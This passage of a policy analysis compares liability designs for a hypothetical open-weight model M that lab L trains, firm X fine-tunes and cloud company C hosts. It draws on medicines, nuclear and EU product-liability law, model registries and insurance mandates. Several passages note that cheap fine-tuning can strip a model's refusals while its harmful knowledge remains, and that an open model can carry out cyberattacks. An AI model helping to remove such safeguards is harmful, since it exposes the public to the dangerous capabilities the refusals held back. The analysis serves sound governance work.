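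This is a good objection to holding L liable for whatever a stranger does, but a weaker one to requiring L to try the obvious modifications before publishing M. L knows M better than anyone else, and it can do this work once instead of leaving it to thousands of modifiers.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for everyone, binding rules for original developers, and direct rules for modifiers only if those measures prove insufficient. In early 2025 they wrote that confirmed cases of harm from modified models were "surprisingly scarce", partly because it is hard to trace a harm to a modification. The 2026 tests on Zhipu's model are stronger evidence of what modifiers could do, but they don't show that modifiers have caused harm. Now that a model that capable is openly available, waiting for confirmed harm looks riskier than it did when they wrote.

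Direct rules could be fairly light. Williams and colleagues suggest that a modifier might only have to stay within the original developer's safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. L's might cover fine-tuning with up to 10^24 operations on data unrelated to weapons. The shop would be well within those limits and have no duties under the rules, while X would fall outside them and have to test its model.

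The limits are hard to set. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that gives a guaranteed bound on how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon. L could only try a range of modifications and leave a safety margin, so a modifier who stayed within the limits might still produce something dangerous.

Limiting a modifier's duties to its own changes, as the EU does for most models, also reduces the modifier's work. X would describe its 5 trillion new tokens without having to reconstruct L's 20 trillion. This works for documentation but not for safety testing, because a danger may come from the combination of the original model and the changes. M might contain harmful information but be trained to refuse requests for it, and X's training might remove the refusals without adding any harmful information. A description of X's data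 would not show this danger, so X has to test the whole model.

Testing the whole model against M's published results would also solve the problem of the chain. Y and Z would make the same comparison as X, so the firms would gain nothing by dividing the work. A proper test, assumed earlier to cost $1 million, would add a little over 2% to each firm's $42 million training bill.

The same test would cost more than 200 times what the testers spent on Zhipu's model. A law could hardly require that test of everyone who fine-tunes an open model at home, so it would have to exempt small modifiers, including some who remove safeguards on purpose. In those cases, L's tests before publication are the last chance to find out how dangerous a modified M could be.

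## Should one party be responsible, or several?

By the time a fine-tuned copy of M reaches a customer, lab L has trained it, firm X has altered it and cloud company C is running it. Any of them might have been able to prevent an accident. A law can make one of them responsible, make them all responsible, or let them nominate somebody. Existing laws on medicines, nuclear power and consumer products provide an example of each approach.

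The examples involve two kinds of responsibility. A company can owe duties to a regulator, such as testing a model, and it can owe compensation to people the model harms. Frontier-model laws, like medicines law, deal mostly with duties to regulators, while nuclear and product-liability law determine who pays the victims.

### Medicines: a company takes on the role

In the EU, a company needs a marketing authorisation to sell a medicine, and the holder of that authorisation is responsible for the product. The holder must be based in the EU but need not have invented or made the medicine. It may appoint a local representative but remains legally responsible. BioNTech and Pfizer developed the Covid-19 vaccine Comirnaty together, and Pfizer makes many of the doses, but the holder is a German subsidiary of BioNTech. If doctors report an unexpected side effect, the regulator knows which company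 must investigate.

Because the holder applies for the role, the regulator never has to decide who made the medicine. L and C could similarly agree which of them would be the holder for M. A generic manufacturer needs its own authorisation, but it can rely on the original company's trials once the original's protection has expired. In the same way, X could become the holder for its version of M and rely on L's records of the original training, though it would still have to test the whole model.

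The legislation replacing the EU's medicines rules enters into force on 23 December, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026), but will not apply until 2028, according to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*.

### Nuclear accidents: only the operator pays

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022) is the text of a treaty among 16 countries. It makes the operator of a nuclear plant the only party liable for an accident there. The operator is whoever the national authority recognises as such. If a faulty pump causes a leak, the victims can claim from the operator without proving that anyone was careless, but they cannot sue the pump's manufacturer. The operator can recover the money from the manufacturer only if their contract allows it. Each country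 must set the operator's liability at €700 million or more per accident, with lower minimums for less dangerous sites. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Insurance Requirements Related to Transport and Transit Provided in Nuclear Liability Conventions* (2025), every nuclear liability treaty also requires the operator to hold insurance or other financial security.

The official commentary, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), gives two main reasons for this arrangement. If suppliers were liable too, each would need insurance against the same accident, which would use up insurers' limited capacity. Victims would also face long lawsuits over who was at fault.

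The treaty lets one operator take over another's liability for nuclear material in transit only if it has a direct economic interest in the material. Otherwise, companies could pass their liability to an operator in a country with a lower limit just to get cheaper insurance. A similar rule for AI would prevent L from nominating a company with no stake in M.

Cristian Trout proposed a nuclear-style regime for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). The developer of a frontier model would be the only party liable for certain catastrophes, regardless of fault, and would have to carry insurance. Trout would cap this liability, but well above what the developer could pay from its own funds. Such a cap need not make developers more careless, because bankruptcy already limits what they can pay.

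The comparison is weaker once M has been copied. Nuclear fuel is in one place at a time, so the treaty can usually hold the operator who has it liable, whereas M can be at L, at C and on thousands of private machines at once. If nuclear material is stolen or abandoned, the last operator to hold it remains liable. If the same rule applied to published weights, L could have to pay for any harm strangers caused with M, a risk few insurers would want to cover.

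### Defective products: the victim chooses whom to sue

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes several companies liable at once. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one that the claimant has shown to be likely.

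Suppose a German company builds M into an app that controls home heating, and a fault in M starts a fire that does €300,000 of damage to a family's house. The family can claim from the app's maker or from L, as the maker of the defective component. Because L is outside the EU, its authorised representative and any importer of M are liable too. The family can collect the full amount from any one of them, and whoever pays can then seek contributions from the others. No contract between the companies can reduce the family's claim.

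If the family can't identify a responsible company in the EU, it can ask the app's distributor to name one. The distributor becomes liable unless it names either such a company or its own supplier within a month.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market counts as a manufacturer. Unless product-safety rules set a different threshold, a change is substantial if it makes the product more dangerous and alters its performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. Removing M's refusals for a few thousand dollars might qualify as a substantial change, even though it would use far less compute than the EU's one-third test requires.

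A modifier is not liable if it proves that the defect is in a part its changes did not affect. X would find this hard to prove, because fine-tuning can change any of the weights. L has a similar defence if the defect probably arose after it supplied M. Each company has to prove its own defence, so the family doesn't have to work out which round of training caused the defect.

The directive would do little after a large cyberattack. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used purely for work, and loss or corruption of data not used for work at all. If an attacker used M to shut down a hospital's computers, an injured patient might have a claim, but the hospital would not.

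*AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026) suggests that a similar American doctrine, chain-of-distribution liability, could be useful for AI. The paper finds that India's consumer law technically seems to cover everyone in the AI chain, but questions how well the law's categories fit, since data suppliers and model developers could both count as "manufacturers".

### Who could have prevented the harm?

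Economists who study accident law generally want liability to fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this principle to AI and adds that if several parties can each reduce the harm, any party that escapes liability will invest too little in prevention. This risk of underinvestment is a strong objection to copying the nuclear rule.

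Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone will use M, through C's service, to do $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $2 million a year. A better filter at L would halve it, and checks on C's customers would halve it again, to $500,000. Each measure costs $200,000 a year, so both are worth having. If only L is liable, C has no reason to check its customers unless L pays it to.

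If L and C split the damages equally, each saves $250,000 by adding its measure to the other's, so both will act. If they split the damages with two more companies, then once either L or C has acted, the other would save only $125,000 by acting too, so it would not. Sharing liability gives each company some reason to be careful, but that reason weakens as the number of companies grows.

Duties to a regulator do not have this problem, because the regulator can require the whole filter from L and all the checks from C. This is a good reason to give each duty to the party best able to perform it, even if the law divides compensation differently.

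*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an AI system as a stack of layers, from the computing hardware to the records of what the system did, and suggests that whoever controls the layer that failed should be liable. Being recorded as the owner of the finished system would not by itself make a customer responsible for layers it can't control, so L could not sign away its responsibility for M's training. This approach is less helpful when no single layer has clearly failed, as when L leaves dangerous knowledge in M and X removes the refusals that kept that knowledge from users.

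### Registering a model

Nominating a responsible party works only if regulators and customers can find out who it is. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly argued in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023) that the public could not see who might be responsible for the risks of generative AI. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, developed the registry proposal in *AI Model Registries* (2024). Developers would have to report qualifying models and provide safety information before public deployment.

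*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield 2026) explains how the original proposal would work. A developer would confidentially tell the government how large its model was, what data it had used, which tests it had run and what risks it knew of. The model would not have to pass any test. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new worker has permission to work. The government could also make businesses stop using M by suspending its registration.

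Companies doing business in a US state must name an agent there to receive legal papers, so a claimant doesn't have to trace the owners. Hadfield wants a similar system for autonomous AI agents, and a model registry could require L to name an agent for legal papers too. The ownership registers in New York and Illinois cover only large developers, but this model registry would list M no matter how little L earned.

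The buyers' duty would also help with foreign models. If Alibaba did not register a qualifying model, Airbnb could not lawfully buy access to it. Hadfield leaves open whether the check should apply to a business that downloads open weights for its own use, noting that open models were then well below the frontier. The question is more urgent now that Zhipu has released an open model that can carry out complete cyberattacks.

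A registry could also let a host or large user register a model that nobody else had claimed. If L closed, C could take over responsibility for M or stop selling it. C could test M and monitor its customers, but it could not reconstruct the training records.

### Representatives for foreign labs

The EU's AI Act requires most foreign providers to appoint a representative. The representative checks that the provider has prepared its documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office. If it has reason to believe the provider is breaking the act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The resignation is a useful warning, but it leaves the EU without a local contact when it most needs one.

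The representative doesn't need to be wealthy, because the act's fines for general-purpose models apply to the provider. EU law is stricter about medical devices. If a foreign manufacturer neglects its duties, its representative is liable along with it for defective devices.

The Product Liability Directive may have a similar effect for AI. Its definition of an authorised representative covers anyone in the EU with a written mandate to perform specified tasks for a manufacturer. L's representative under the AI Act seems to fit, so the family whose house burned might be able to sue the representative. A small compliance firm that took the job for a modest fee would then want insurance, or a promise from L to cover the firm's losses.

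### Passing information along the chain

If several companies share responsibility, each depends on information from the others. The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build systems on it. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) notes that duties under the EU's voluntary code of practice apply whether a lab builds the model into its own product or supplies it to another company. The paper also cites a British government assessment that smaller firms have fewer resources to check whether the models they use comply with the law. That supports having the lab check compliance once and share the results.

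Developers also need to hear about accidents from the companies that use or host their models. The AI Act requires a business that uses a high-risk system to tell its provider about serious incidents, but it doesn't generally require a host such as C to tell L when it learns of an attack involving M. EU chemicals law is a better precedent, because it requires every company in the supply chain to pass new information about hazards up to its supplier. A similar duty on commercial hosts would be a small burden and would let L warn its other customers.

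### Comparing the designs for M

| | L alone, as with a nuclear operator | Everyone who trained, altered or sold M | A holder the parties nominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there always someone to contact? | Only while L exists and the law can reach it | Usually, since the seller is often local | Yes, if nobody may sell M without a holder |
| Can that party reduce the risk? | In training, but not in C's service or X's changes | Each can reduce part of it | Only if the others give it the power |
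| Can it pay? | Only with insurance | Yes, if any of them is rich | Only if the law checks |
| Are duties duplicated? | No | Often, including insurance and legal costs | Seldom |

No single design does well on all four points, but a legislator can combine designs. A nominated holder could keep M's file and answer the regulator, while L, X and C each carried out the safety duties within their control. Victims could still claim from any of them. The companies would duplicate some insurance, but much less testing and paperwork.

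### What if the nominee is an empty company?

An AI company might nominate a shell subsidiary with no money as the responsible party. Even if the company is responsible, it may have too little to lose to be careful enough. Suppose it has $300 million in assets and there is a 0.1% chance each year that its model will cause $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the company can lose no more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $300,000 a year.

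Compulsory insurance would reduce this gap. A policy that paid up to $1 billion would have an expected cost of $1 million a year, so the premium would be at least that much. The insurer could charge less if L tested M properly, or refuse cover if L did not. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that insurers sometimes reduce harm this way, but that others have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Trout recommends a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks, preferably through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. The mandate would bar pure captives, which insure only their own parent group, because they would leave the risk within the group. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, which would presumably gain from a mandate but did not fund the research.

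Insurers may also struggle to define what they are covering. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover different incidents need. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that American nuclear law caps liability at the most insurance the industry can obtain. The total is about $16 billion, including a pool that every reactor operator must pay into after a large accident. More than 90 reactors share the cost, but there are only a handful of frontier labs, so each lab would have to promise far more for a pool of the same size.

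A minimum capital rule is simpler, but the right amount is hard to set. A $50 million reserve would cover L's fines in New York or Illinois many times over, but only a twentieth of the $1 billion in damage that California treats as catastrophic. Requiring L to hold $1 billion would put it out of business.

A guarantee from a parent or investor would avoid tying up L's money. US nuclear regulators accept such guarantees for the cost of dismantling a reactor if the parent passes a financial test. If backer I signed one for M, the regulator could collect from the backer without having to prove, as a bank regulator might, that the backer controlled L. The backer would want something in return. A lab without a rich backer would have to buy insurance instead.

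A well-insured shell company could compensate M's victims but not stop M from harming more people. The EU's rule for consortia has a similar weakness when the coordinator is only an administrative office. The nominee should therefore need written authority to see the training records, suspend access to M and halt further training. It should also have to name a manager who will use those powers, as British banks do. Until L found a nominee that met these conditions, the regulator could hold every company that had trained or sold M jointly responsible, which would give them all a reason to find one quickly.
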